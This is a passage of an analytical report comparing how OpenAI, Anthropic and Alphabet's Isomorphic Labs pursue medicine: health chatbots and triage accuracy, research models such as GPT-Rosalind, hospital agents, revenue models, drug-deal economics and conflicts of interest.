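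Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety review before release, like a medical device. Reviewing every possible health answer would be impractical, and a company can replace its model several times a year. Requiring companies to test each new model's emergency advice seems more workable and would address the most dangerous errors.

### Compared with what?

The case for ChatGPT Health depends partly on what people would do without it. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and people in places far from a hospital send about 580,000 health messages a week, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). A large share of questions would come outside clinic hours anyway, because a clinic that opens from 8 to 5 on weekdays is closed for about 60% of the hours when most people are awake. Still, someone with a question on a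 Saturday night often can't reach their own doctor, and ChatGPT answers immediately.

The main alternative to ChatGPT Health is searching the web. The Oxford trial found no advantage for chatbots over people's usual methods, but it tested older models. Another alternative is an online symptom checker, which takes users through a fixed series of questions. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used data from 37 emergency department patients to compare advice from two symptom checkers and ChatGPT with doctors' judgments. The advice was unsafe in 14% of cases for Ada, 19% for WebMD, 22% for ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 41% with GPT-3.5.

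*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a more recent paper, compared ChatGPT with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Each made one mistake. ChatGPT sent all five emergency cases to hospital but was too cautious about a kidney infection. The NHS tool sent four of the emergencies to hospital and referred the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, to a nurse by telephone. Five emergencies are too few to establish which is safer.

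For people who would otherwise wait or go without care, even advice to see a doctor within 48 hours may get them treated sooner, so an answer that a study counts as under-triage could still leave them better off. But if someone was about to call an ambulance and asks ChatGPT first, a wrong answer delays their care. Existing studies don't show how many users belong to each group, and that may affect the product's overall benefit as much as its error rate does.

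ChatGPT Health is probably most reliably useful for tasks that leave time to correct a mistake, such as preparing for an appointment. One early user told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline to share with a physical therapist. The therapist could correct an error in that timeline at the next visit. Someone who relies on ChatGPT during an asthma attack may not have time to get a second opinion.

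## What else do the three companies offer in research and care?

Besides ChatGPT Health, OpenAI sells a research model to drug companies and a version of ChatGPT to hospitals. Anthropic also sells to hospitals and insurers, and lets people connect their health records to Claude. Isomorphic Labs only designs drugs, but Google, its sister company within Alphabet, offers hospital software and studies chatbots that talk to patients.

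### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic presented Claude Science. It is a version of OpenAI's general models specialized for biology, chemistry and drug discovery, and it is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), scientists can use it to review literature, interpret data, plan experiments and run other scientific software.

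Claude Science is an app that runs general models, so OpenAI's closest equivalent is Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace presented alongside the GPT-Rosalind model on OpenAI's *Rosalind* page. Researchers can also use GPT-Rosalind in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where a plugin connects it to more than 50 databases and other tools. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's ordinary models, but only organizations that pass a review can use it with GPT-Rosalind. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told R&D World that the specialized model has deeper knowledge of the field.

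The most informative test at the launch came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI. GPT-Rosalind had to predict the function of RNA sequences and propose new ones. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts for prediction and around the 84th for new sequences. Counting only the best of ten attempts gives the model an advantage unless the experts had as many, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

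Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. GPT-Rosalind had the best published score on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. On LABBench2, which covers a range of research tasks, it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only six of 11 tasks. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning a gene.

A later version of GPT-Rosalind builds on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the two models on three tests that OpenAI designed. The last column shows how much less text, measured in tokens, GPT-Rosalind used.

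| Test | Subject | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | Fixing and improving laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

Specialization clearly helped with laboratory procedures. On the other two tests it added only one or two points, and the specialized model still failed on more than 70% of the material. Those two results are mildly encouraging for Anthropic, which relies on general models in Claude Science. OpenAI's newer general model, GPT-6 Astra, is not in the comparison and may do as well as the specialized model.

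R&D World also reports that GPT-Rosalind had the best overall score on LifeSciBench, another OpenAI test, ahead of GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude is not on that list, so a laboratory can't use the result to choose between GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

Some organizations use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute as customers in April and later added Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk and scientists at the Allen Institute also use Anthropic's Claude Science. On 11 September OpenAI ended GPT-Rosalind's research preview and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide.

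OpenAI does not appear to have drug programs of its own, though it could have one it has not disclosed. In both GPT-Rosalind announcements, it describes helping other organizations with their research and mentions no disease or molecule that it is pursuing itself. Its nearest equivalent is a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to explore designing proteins and catalysts with AI.

### ChatGPT for Healthcare

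OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, at almost the same time as the similarly named ChatGPT Health. Hospitals and other healthcare organizations buy ChatGPT for Healthcare for their staff. Clinicians use it to search medical evidence and summarize records, and office staff use it to draft forms and letters. OpenAI will sign a HIPAA business associate agreement with these customers. On its help page, OpenAI promises not to train its models on anything the customers share.

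In April, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for individual clinicians in the United States. It introduced the HealthBench Professional test at the same time (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

Since 1 September, hospitals have been able to connect ChatGPT to their Epic records systems. A doctor can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarizes the new results, medicines and specialists' notes and shows where in the chart it found them. A separate plugin searches nine official sources, including drug labels and the US register of clinical trials. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists seven launch partners, among them the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and UCSF.

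OpenAI had physicians evaluate ChatGPT's answers in 27 kinds of clinical work with connected records, such as reviewing medications or preparing a handover to another doctor. Of their 4,363 ratings, 99.1% judged the answer safe and about 40 did not. OpenAI gives one figure for all 27 tasks, so answers may have been less safe than average in the riskier ones. In another evaluation, physicians reviewed hundreds of answers that drew on five connected data sources. For each source, they rated more than 93% of the answers "good" or better for accuracy. Up to 7% fell short, and a doctor would have to check the sources to catch them.

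### Agents that operate hospital software

According to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, on 16 November the company improved the product's clinical answers, added more than 20 plugins from other healthcare companies, and introduced agents that operate clinical software. The plugins include UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult, and Availity, which connects clinics with insurers.

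The agents, the most ambitious addition, look at a screen, click, type and move between programs as a person would, so they can use software that has no other way to exchange data. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan. Many insurers won't pay for a scan unless they have approved it first, a step known as prior authorization. The facts the insurer needs are often already in the patient's record, but an employee has to find and copy them into the insurer's website. An agent can do that copying. The hospital decides what the agent may open and which steps need a person's approval, and it can keep a log of what the agent did.

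OpenAI is developing computer-use agents with the insurer Cigna, the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health, and Abridge and Ambience, which make software that writes doctors' notes. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes this work as testing, though other customers can already use the agents.

The evidence so far comes from simulated records. In a test OpenAI ran with physicians, GPT-6 Astra worked through a doctor's inbox. For a child with a fracture, for example, it read the notes and the child's recorded weight, then drafted instructions on ibuprofen doses and cast care. It left the message unsent and the notes unsigned so a clinician could check them. Pennic (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of the work safe across 325 tasks. In 93% of 646 assessments, physicians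 called the work very or extremely helpful.

If the 99% refers to whole tasks, about three of the 325 had a safety problem. At that rate, a hospital that gave an agent 1,000 such messages a day would get around ten unsafe drafts daily. This is tolerable if clinicians read each draft carefully, but people tend to read less carefully when nearly everything they check is right.

An agent can also fail to finish a job without doing anything unsafe. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents complete administrative work, at Stanford in April, using a simulated records system, two insurers' websites and a fax program. Experts wrote 135 tasks and divided them into 1,698 steps. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 82.8% of the steps but only 36.3% of the whole tasks.

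The gap is so large because one mistake can spoil a long task, and these tasks averaged between 12 and 13 steps. If mistakes were independent, an agent would have to get about 99.2% of the steps right to finish nine tasks in ten. GPT-6 Astra came out after this test and probably does much better, but OpenAI's safety rating doesn't measure how often it would finish. Testing it on the same Stanford tasks would be a good way to find out.

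### Claude for hospitals, insurers and patients

Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January 2026, four days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Most of Claude for Healthcare is designed for care providers, as *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* says in comparing the two products. But the January launches were broader than that comparison suggests, because Anthropic also introduced a service for patients and OpenAI introduced a product for hospitals.

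For hospitals and insurers, Claude can search Medicare's coverage rules, the official codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the national register of healthcare providers. Anthropic also supplies a template for prior authorization, in which Claude compares the patient's record with the insurer's rules and clinical guidelines, then proposes a decision for the insurer to review. Claude can help a hospital appeal a refusal and help the insurer process the appeal, so it could end up on both sides of the same dispute. That might settle simple cases faster, but a mistake the model tends to make could pass both sides' checks.

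Anthropic's largest known customer for this kind of work is Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the biggest US health insurer. In July Optum agreed to use Claude in processing claims and payments (Pennic, 2026, *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims*). At the January launch, Anthropic cited Claude Opus 4.5's scores on medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks as evidence for the product. The Stanford test is better evidence because outsiders ran it, though it also used a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

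On the day OpenAI introduced its agents, Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI can help with paperwork now, but will need better information and more safety testing before it can act independently for a patient. He expects the first such tasks to be low-risk. His remarks were more cautious than OpenAI's announcement, but the two companies are close in practice, because OpenAI's agents also do mostly paperwork and can leave the final step to a person.

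Reducing doctors' paperwork may not lead to more care for patients. *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) cites a randomized trial, with 238 doctors, of two AI tools that write notes from a conversation with a patient. One tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other made no statistically significant difference. The trial measured time on notes, so it can't show whether patients got appointments sooner. The conference moderator, Christina Farr, raised the concern that people who ask a chatbot about their health may then want tests and appointments, which would add to the demand on clinics that are already full.

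Anthropic's service for patients resembles ChatGPT Health. Subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans in the United States can connect their medical records through HealthEx, a startup that gathers records in one place. They can also connect Function Health's laboratory tests, Apple Health and Android's Health Connect. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expects people to ask what a result means, how it has changed and what to raise with their doctor.

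In January, all these connections were in beta or about to enter it. Claude users with Android phones could connect their data months before ChatGPT Health offered the same. But ChatGPT Health is open to people on free accounts, which gives it a much larger potential audience. Anthropic promised in January not to train its models on users' health data. It published no test of how good Claude's advice is when users connect their records.

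### Google's work outside Isomorphic Labs

Google's most ambitious health project is the AI co-clinician, a research system meant to help doctors diagnose and treat patients in everyday care. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) introduced it for Google DeepMind on 30 April in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*.

DeepMind had physicians blindly compare answers from its AI co-clinician with those from other AI tools. They preferred the co-clinician to GPT-5.4 with web search by 63% to 30%, according to MindStudio's *Google DeepMind's AI Co-Clinician*. The co-clinician made no critical error in 97 of 98 queries, but with so few queries, the true rate of critical errors could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

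In simulated consultations, the co-clinician matched physicians in 68 of 140 aspects of the work, slightly under half. The Decoder reports that experienced doctors were better above all at spotting critical warning signs and at physical examinations. Some weakness there matters less in a system that supports a doctor, who can notice the warning sign, than in a chatbot that advises a patient at home with no doctor present.

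Google has tested AMIE, an older research system that interviews patients and reasons about their diagnosis, beyond written and simulated cases. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 11 March 2026) describes a study of AMIE with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google is also working on a larger study of conversational AI in online care across the United States, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Random assignment would let researchers compare similar patients with and without the AI, a comparison that neither HealthBench nor the Mount Sinai test could provide.

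Google's most established medical AI has the much narrower task of examining photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. It has provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, according to Google Research, and patients can get a result in as little as two minutes.

Google was later than its rivals to offer hospitals a general product of this kind. On 10 November 2026, Google Cloud announced Gemini for healthcare, which is meant for care providers and insurers. It connects to health records and claims systems, finds information about a patient, prepares paperwork and checks insurance details. It is available only as a preview (Hughes, 2026, *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*).

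Google, which owns the fitness tracker maker Fitbit, began a public preview of an AI health coach for Fitbit users in October 2025. It has also built a personal health agent for research. In a study published in *Nature* in October 2026, the agent did better than the ordinary Gemini model on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps, according to Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*. The tasks and definitions of safety differ from those behind the 99% safety ratings OpenAI reports for hospital work, so the figures don't show that Google's system is more dangerous.

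### Where the companies compete

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tools | Claude Science | GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Workbench | AI co-scientist, AlphaFold |
| Software for hospitals and insurers | Claude for Healthcare | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Gemini for healthcare (preview) |
| Personal health data | Connected records for paying US users | ChatGPT Health | Fitbit's health coach (preview), personal health agent (research) |
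| Its own drug programs | Preclinical | None announced | Preclinical, at Isomorphic Labs |
| Closed engine for drug design | None known | None known | IsoDDE |

The three companies compete most directly in hospital software, where all of them now offer AI that reads patients' records and prepares paperwork for insurers. Hospitals are unlikely to change supplier often, because they have to connect each new product to their records system, train their staff and satisfy their lawyers. Signing up customers early could therefore matter more than small differences between the models.

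Research tools are easier to combine. At UCSF, for instance, some scientists use Claude Science, and the university is testing ChatGPT with its hospital records. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank research hypotheses, overlaps with only part of what Claude Science does, and a laboratory could use both. Google also makes Health Connect, the software through which its rivals' products, Claude and ChatGPT, receive data from Android phones.

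Of the three companies, only Isomorphic Labs is building a private set of models for drug design. A laboratory can subscribe to Claude or apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, but a drug company can benefit from IsoDDE only by partnering with Isomorphic Labs on a particular program. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore compete with Isomorphic Labs for the same research budgets while selling different products.

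## How does each company expect to earn money from medicine?

Anthropic charges drug companies and laboratories to use Claude. Isomorphic Labs receives a fee when a drug company signs a research deal, and can earn far more if the drugs succeed. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to the public at no extra charge, which may attract subscribers, and sells separate products to hospitals and drug companies.

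### Anthropic's subscriptions and usage fees

A scientist can use Claude Science with an ordinary Claude subscription. Companies generally pay for their employees' accounts and for the amount of text the models read and write, so Anthropic earns more when they give an agent hours of work than when they ask a quick question. MedCity News reported that Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to healthcare and life sciences, pitched Claude Science at the June launch as a product that can "run the work", not just help with it. But when Claude runs a protein design model on rented processors, the laboratory pays the rental company for them.

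According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic offers Claude Science to researchers free or at a discount because Kauderer-Abrams thinks having scientists test the limits of the models matters more for now than earning money from the tool itself.

Drug companies also use Claude for a lot of ordinary office work, and much of the income from that work would continue even if Claude never helped anyone find a drug. Eli Lilly started with Claude in 2024, opened it to about 10,000 people in July 2025 and extended it to the whole company in April 2026. More than 50,000 employees now use it, including in legal and finance, but Lilly began trying Claude Science only in October. These figures come from 动脉网 (2026), in *Anthropic登陆纳斯达克，募资超千亿美元成全球史上最大IPO*, a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's share sale. At Sanofi, about 60,000 people a day use an internal assistant that runs on Claude. Sanofi calls that a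 majority of its staff in a customer statement on Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*.

Novo Nordisk's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 16 September 2026, begins with a project to test Claude Science on the steps of research and development where the two companies expect it to help most. Jensen reported that Novo also plans to use Anthropic's models to write software. The price and length of the agreement are not public, so it could be anything from a paid trial to a large commitment.

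### Medicine in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. In the prospectus's opening letter, the founders name four areas where AI could most improve people's lives, starting with biology and medicine. The company writes that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine", a line quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*.

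pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) quotes the passage on drug development. Anthropic names three groups that use Claude for this work: "our customers, our biotechnology partners, and our own researchers". It presents its molecular biology laboratory and its purchase of the startup Coefficient Bio as ways to build better tools for the industry. It also cites a forecast that the world will spend more than $2 trillion on medicines in 2026. That figure says little about Anthropic's opportunity, because it is what patients, insurers and governments pay for drugs. The research budgets of the large drug companies, $150 billion to $200 billion a year, are a better upper limit, and much of that money goes to trials.

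Anthropic gives no revenue figure or forecast for medicine, according to 动脉网. It discloses that nine of the ten largest drug companies each pay it at least $100,000 a year. That adds up to at least $900,000 a year, compared with the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The true figure must be much higher, given how many people at Lilly and Sanofi use Claude, but investors can't tell whether medicine brings in 1% of revenue or 10%.

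Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from August that Anthropic was using talk of a bigger push into health care and biology to reassure investors before the share sale. The sale gave the company a reason to publicize these plans early, though that doesn't make them insincere. Anthropic now has to show growth and profit. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million and spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure.

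### Isomorphic Labs' fees, milestones and royalties

Isomorphic Labs could have sold access to IsoDDE as software. Marta Zanchi, an investor at NINA Capital, told pharmaphorum that many AI companies first tried to sell their technology to drug companies this way and that it "hasn't really worked very well". Many of them now develop drugs jointly with drug companies. A drug company that doubts a newcomer's software may still pay for a molecule it has seen work.

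In such a deal, the drug company typically pays an upfront fee and a milestone payment each time the program reaches an agreed step, such as the first patient in a trial. If the drug reaches the market, the designer also receives a royalty, a percentage of sales.

Isomorphic Labs disclosed the terms of its first two deals in January 2024. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, and royalties of up to a low double-digit percentage of sales. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront for work on three targets, cover some of the research costs, and pay up to $1.2 billion in milestones, plus royalties. News reports valued the two deals at nearly $3 billion, but only the $82.5 million in upfront payments, less than 3% of the total, was certain.

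In February 2025, after a year of working together, Novartis expanded its agreement by up to three programs on the same financial terms. The sums in the later agreements with Johnson & Johnson and MSD do not appear to be public.

Under the MSD deal, Isomorphic Labs will design small molecules for a single cancer target, according to Robinson. MSD has a strong reason to look for new cancer drugs because it will lose patent protection on Keytruda, a cancer medicine that brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

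Isomorphic Labs has to pay for the research and first trials of its own drugs, but it can then ask a much higher price when it licenses them out, which it plans to do after early trials. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront in 2023 for zasocitinib, Nimbus's psoriasis pill, after good Phase 2 results. A drug that has passed only Phase 1 would sell for much less, because drugs fail most often in Phase 2.

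### OpenAI's free users and paying hospitals

| OpenAI product | Who uses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Adults in the United States | No extra charge; some users already pay for a ChatGPT plan |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual clinicians in the United States | Nobody, it is free |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Staff of hospitals and other care providers | The employer |
| GPT-Rosalind | Scientists at approved organizations | The organization |

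The free products can lead people to the paid ones. A patient who has connected ten years of records has a reason to stay with ChatGPT and perhaps to pay for a better model. If a million people subscribed to a $20 monthly plan because of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI would take in $240 million a year, before the cost of answering their questions. Doctors who like the free version for clinicians may ask their hospital to buy the full product.

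OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic to earn money from the public. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's growth comes mainly from business customers.

Advertising could also bring in money. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not place them near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This rule is separate from OpenAI's promises about using people's health records. If it lasts, it keeps ads away from most of what people do in ChatGPT Health. That is costly for OpenAI, because drug companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising prescription medicines to the public in the United States, one of the few countries that allow it. An ad for a diabetes drug would be worth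 most to them beside a question about blood sugar. OpenAI has announced no plan to sell such ads. Health features can still support the advertising business, because people who come to ChatGPT with a medical question may stay to plan a trip or compare washing machines.

### A milestone deal beside a software contract

The headline total of a milestone deal is what the drug's designer would receive if every milestone were met. For example, BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Lilly bet "up to $2.75 billion" on a wider partnership with Insilico.

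The deal covers one target. Its size is a third of Novartis's original agreement with Isomorphic Labs, which covered three: $12.5 million upfront and up to $400 million in milestones. The other assumptions are:

- The $400 million is divided among five steps, as in the table below.
- The program has a 40% chance of producing a drug that enters a trial.
- After that, it succeeds at the industry's average rates: 52% in Phase 1, 28.9% in Phase 2 and about 8% from first trial to approval.
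- Half of approved drugs reach the sales targets.

| Step | Payment | Year | Chance of reaching it | Payment × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $12.5 million | 0 | 100% | $12.5 million |
| First patient in Phase 1 | $10 million | 3 | 40% | $4.0 million |
| Start of Phase 2 | $20 million | 5 | 21% | $4.2 million |
| Start of Phase 3 | $40 million | 7 | 6.0% | $2.4 million |
| Approval | $130 million | 11 | 3.2% | $4.2 million |
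| Sales targets | $200 million | 15 | 1.6% | $3.2 million |
| Total | $412.5 million | | | $30.5 million |

On these assumptions, a deal announced at $412.5 million is worth about $30 million on average, and most of that average comes from rare successes. The designer receives only the upfront fee in six out of ten deals, and collects the full $412.5 million in about one in 60.

If a drug company instead pays $5 million a year for AI software, with a 90% chance of renewing each year, the supplier can expect about $33 million over ten years, nearly the same as from the milestone deal. Discounted at 10% a year, the software contract is worth about $24 million today and the milestone deal about $22 million.

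But the two suppliers face very different risks. The software company knows within a year whether the customer is satisfied, and if it loses the contract, it loses only the future payments. It gets paid even if none of the customer's drugs work. The drug designer may wait a decade to learn whether its best molecule helps patients, and has to pay its scientists in the meantime. But software costs more to run than a reader might guess from the contract. If this customer used as much computing per dollar as Anthropic's average customer did in the third quarter, the software company would spend $2.9 million of each $5 million on computing and infrastructure.

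Royalties make the milestone deal more attractive. A 10% royalty on a drug that sells $1 billion a year for ten years comes to $1 billion. At the 3.2% chance of approval, the expected royalty is about $32 million, more than all the other payments together. It is worth only about $7 million in today's money because the sales start after year 11.

Isomorphic Labs also expects to beat the average success rates. If its technology raised the chance of reaching a trial from 40% to 60% and doubled the success rate in trials, the chance of approval and the expected royalties would both triple, with the chance of approval reaching nearly 10%. A software supplier whose product improved that much could raise its price, but customers who could choose another supplier would resist paying three times as much.

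A designer can reduce its risk by running many programs. With 20 programs like this one, the chance of at least one approval would be about 48% if their results were independent. Isomorphic Labs has more than 20, but all depend on IsoDDE, so a flaw in it could harm many at once.

### Can Anthropic make drugs and sell to drugmakers?

Before it had drug programs, Anthropic presented itself as a toolmaker. TipRanks' *Anthropic’s Claude Enters Pharma Labs as AI Push Speeds Up Drug Work* said that Isomorphic Labs developed drugs, while Anthropic only wanted to help scientists. After the June announcement, EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warned that Anthropic might compete with drugmakers by creating and selling its own medicines.

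Drug companies worry that Anthropic might enter a market they want or learn from the way they use Claude. The second risk is more immediate, because a company's questions to Claude can reveal its targets and failed experiments long before it files a patent. Ramy Farid, chief executive of the software company Schrödinger, told pharmaphorum that everyone has the same algorithms, so an AI company that claims its algorithm as an advantage is "of course lying". He sells a rival method, but if he is even partly right, drug companies' private data is worth more than the tools, and the companies have good reason to guard that data.

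Anthropic replies that it works on diseases its customers pass over. This is true of its known programs, because no big drug company is known to be developing a treatment for the cause of LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an expansion into cancer, but the disclosed cancer work belongs to partners such as Generate Biomedicines.

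The reply still leaves room for other programs. Kauderer-Abrams said that Anthropic would focus "in part" on neglected diseases, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Large companies also now work on rare diseases. AstraZeneca and Sanofi, both Claude customers, have big rare disease businesses, and Sanofi sells a treatment for Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder. Anthropic can change its choice of first projects, and it has made no public commitment to customers to keep to it.

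The data terms are more reassuring, but they do not address the whole concern. In the 2025 version of its standard commercial terms, Anthropic promised not to train its models on business customers' content and gave customers the rights to Claude's output. According to 动脉网, it has made a similar promise in its program for approved life sciences organizations, where it keeps records of use for 30 days to check for misuse but does not train on them.

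Even 30 days of storage can be a problem for a company with a secret molecule, since the data can leak or end up in a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus discusses data retention issues with its Fable model, and lists them among the company's third-quarter difficulties. Anthropic's sales page, *발견에서 실제 적용까지*, tells customers they can handle "proprietary compounds with confidence", but that is advertising and gives them few rights.

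A ban on training also doesn't limit which Anthropic staff may see a customer's work. Anthropic staff spent months on joint research with companies such as BigHat and Enveda, and people remember what they learn. Companies usually address this problem by strictly separating the staff who serve customers from those who make drugs, with outside audits. Anthropic does not appear to have published a rule requiring this. Large drug companies negotiate their own terms, so their contracts may contain one, but small biotechnology companies often have to accept the standard terms.

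In 2025, those standard terms also barred customers from using Claude to build products that competed with Anthropic's. The clause was presumably aimed at rival AI models, but Anthropic now has drug programs too. A cautious lawyer at a company working on muscular dystrophy would want written confirmation that the clause doesn't cover drugs.

Schrödinger is a useful precedent. It has sold simulation software to large drug companies for decades while developing its own drugs and owning part of Nimbus, and its customers stayed. In 2023 it received about $147 million from Nimbus's sale of the drug zasocitinib, nearly as much as its software sales for the whole year. But trials were expensive, and in late 2025 it decided to stop taking new drugs into trials on its own.

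Anthropic's financial interest is probably its best protection against suspicion. A medicine for a disease that affects a few people in a million could hardly earn as much as Anthropic would lose if large drug companies stopped trusting it. This argument would be weaker if one of its programs led to a drug for a common disease. EMARKETER considers partnerships more likely than Anthropic becoming a drugmaker, partly because drug companies have decades of data that Anthropic lacks.

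### Narasimhan's two positions

Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, the first drug company executive to do so (Das, 2026, *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board*). He remains chief executive of Novartis, where two serious trial setbacks have led to criticism of his acquisitions, according to Bilanz's *Novartis-Chef Narasimhan in der Krise* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, appointed him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees, but not the directors they choose, as financially disinterested. His arrival also gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*).

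He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in the company's announcement. If Anthropic's board has to decide whether to pay for a clinical trial, it will need someone who has made that decision before.

But Novartis competes with other Claude customers, including Lilly and Sanofi. Directors don't normally see customers' files, but they do discuss large contracts, product plans and possible acquisitions. A rival might reasonably ask whether Narasimhan leaves the room when its account is discussed. Novartis's work also overlaps somewhat with Anthropic's drug programs. In October 2025 Novartis agreed to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which develops drugs for other forms of muscular dystrophy. Those forms have different causes from the LAMA2 disease, but the companies might compete for the same specialists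 and trial hospitals.

Under Delaware law, directors owe loyalty to the company, and they usually disclose a conflict and abstain from the decision. US antitrust law also bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies once the competing sales pass a threshold. Anthropic sells no drugs, so the ban doesn't obviously apply to its drug work today. It could apply if Anthropic ever sold medicines itself instead of licensing them out.

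### Isomorphic Labs' partners and its own drugs

Isomorphic Labs has the same kind of conflict, but it has never presented itself as only a toolmaker. Its partners knew when they signed that it also designed its own drugs.

The overlap with partners' work is larger at Isomorphic Labs than at Anthropic, because Isomorphic Labs chose cancer and immune disease, two of the most profitable areas in medicine, for its own programs. MSD and Novartis both work on cancer. If IsoDDE revealed a promising pocket on a protein that no partner had asked about, Isomorphic Labs could keep the discovery for itself. It also has to decide which programs get its best chemists and most of its computing power, and it keeps a larger share of the profit from its own drugs.

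Contracts can settle part of this, since they often prevent the designer from working on the partner's target, for itself or anyone else, for a set period. Whether Isomorphic Labs has accepted such terms isn't public. Milestone payments and royalties also give it a stake in its partners' success, which a software supplier paid a yearly fee doesn't have.

Data are harder to keep separate than drug targets. A model trained on MSD's experimental data might make better predictions for Novartis, or for Isomorphic Labs' own drugs, without anyone seeing the original results. Isomorphic Labs has separate versions of IsoDDE for work with partners, which suggests that it keeps at least some of the data apart. A partner can require this separation in its contract and send auditors to check.

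Alphabet stands to gain from both Isomorphic Labs and Anthropic. It owns a stake in Isomorphic Labs, and its subsidiary Google, already a shareholder in Anthropic, agreed to buy another $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the time of the listing.

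## How much has each company staked on medicine?

Isomorphic Labs has staked the most, because designing medicines is its only business. Anthropic has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a lot for a new drug effort but very little for Anthropic. OpenAI has built health into its main product, but its known health purchases are small. The largest promise connected with OpenAI comes from the foundation that controls it.

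A company's stake in medicine includes the money it has put in, as well as the specialist staff, contracts, unfinished research and reputation it would lose by leaving.

### Isomorphic Labs' $7.7 billion

Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion in three announced rounds, by MoveTheNeedle.news's count.

| Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
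| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
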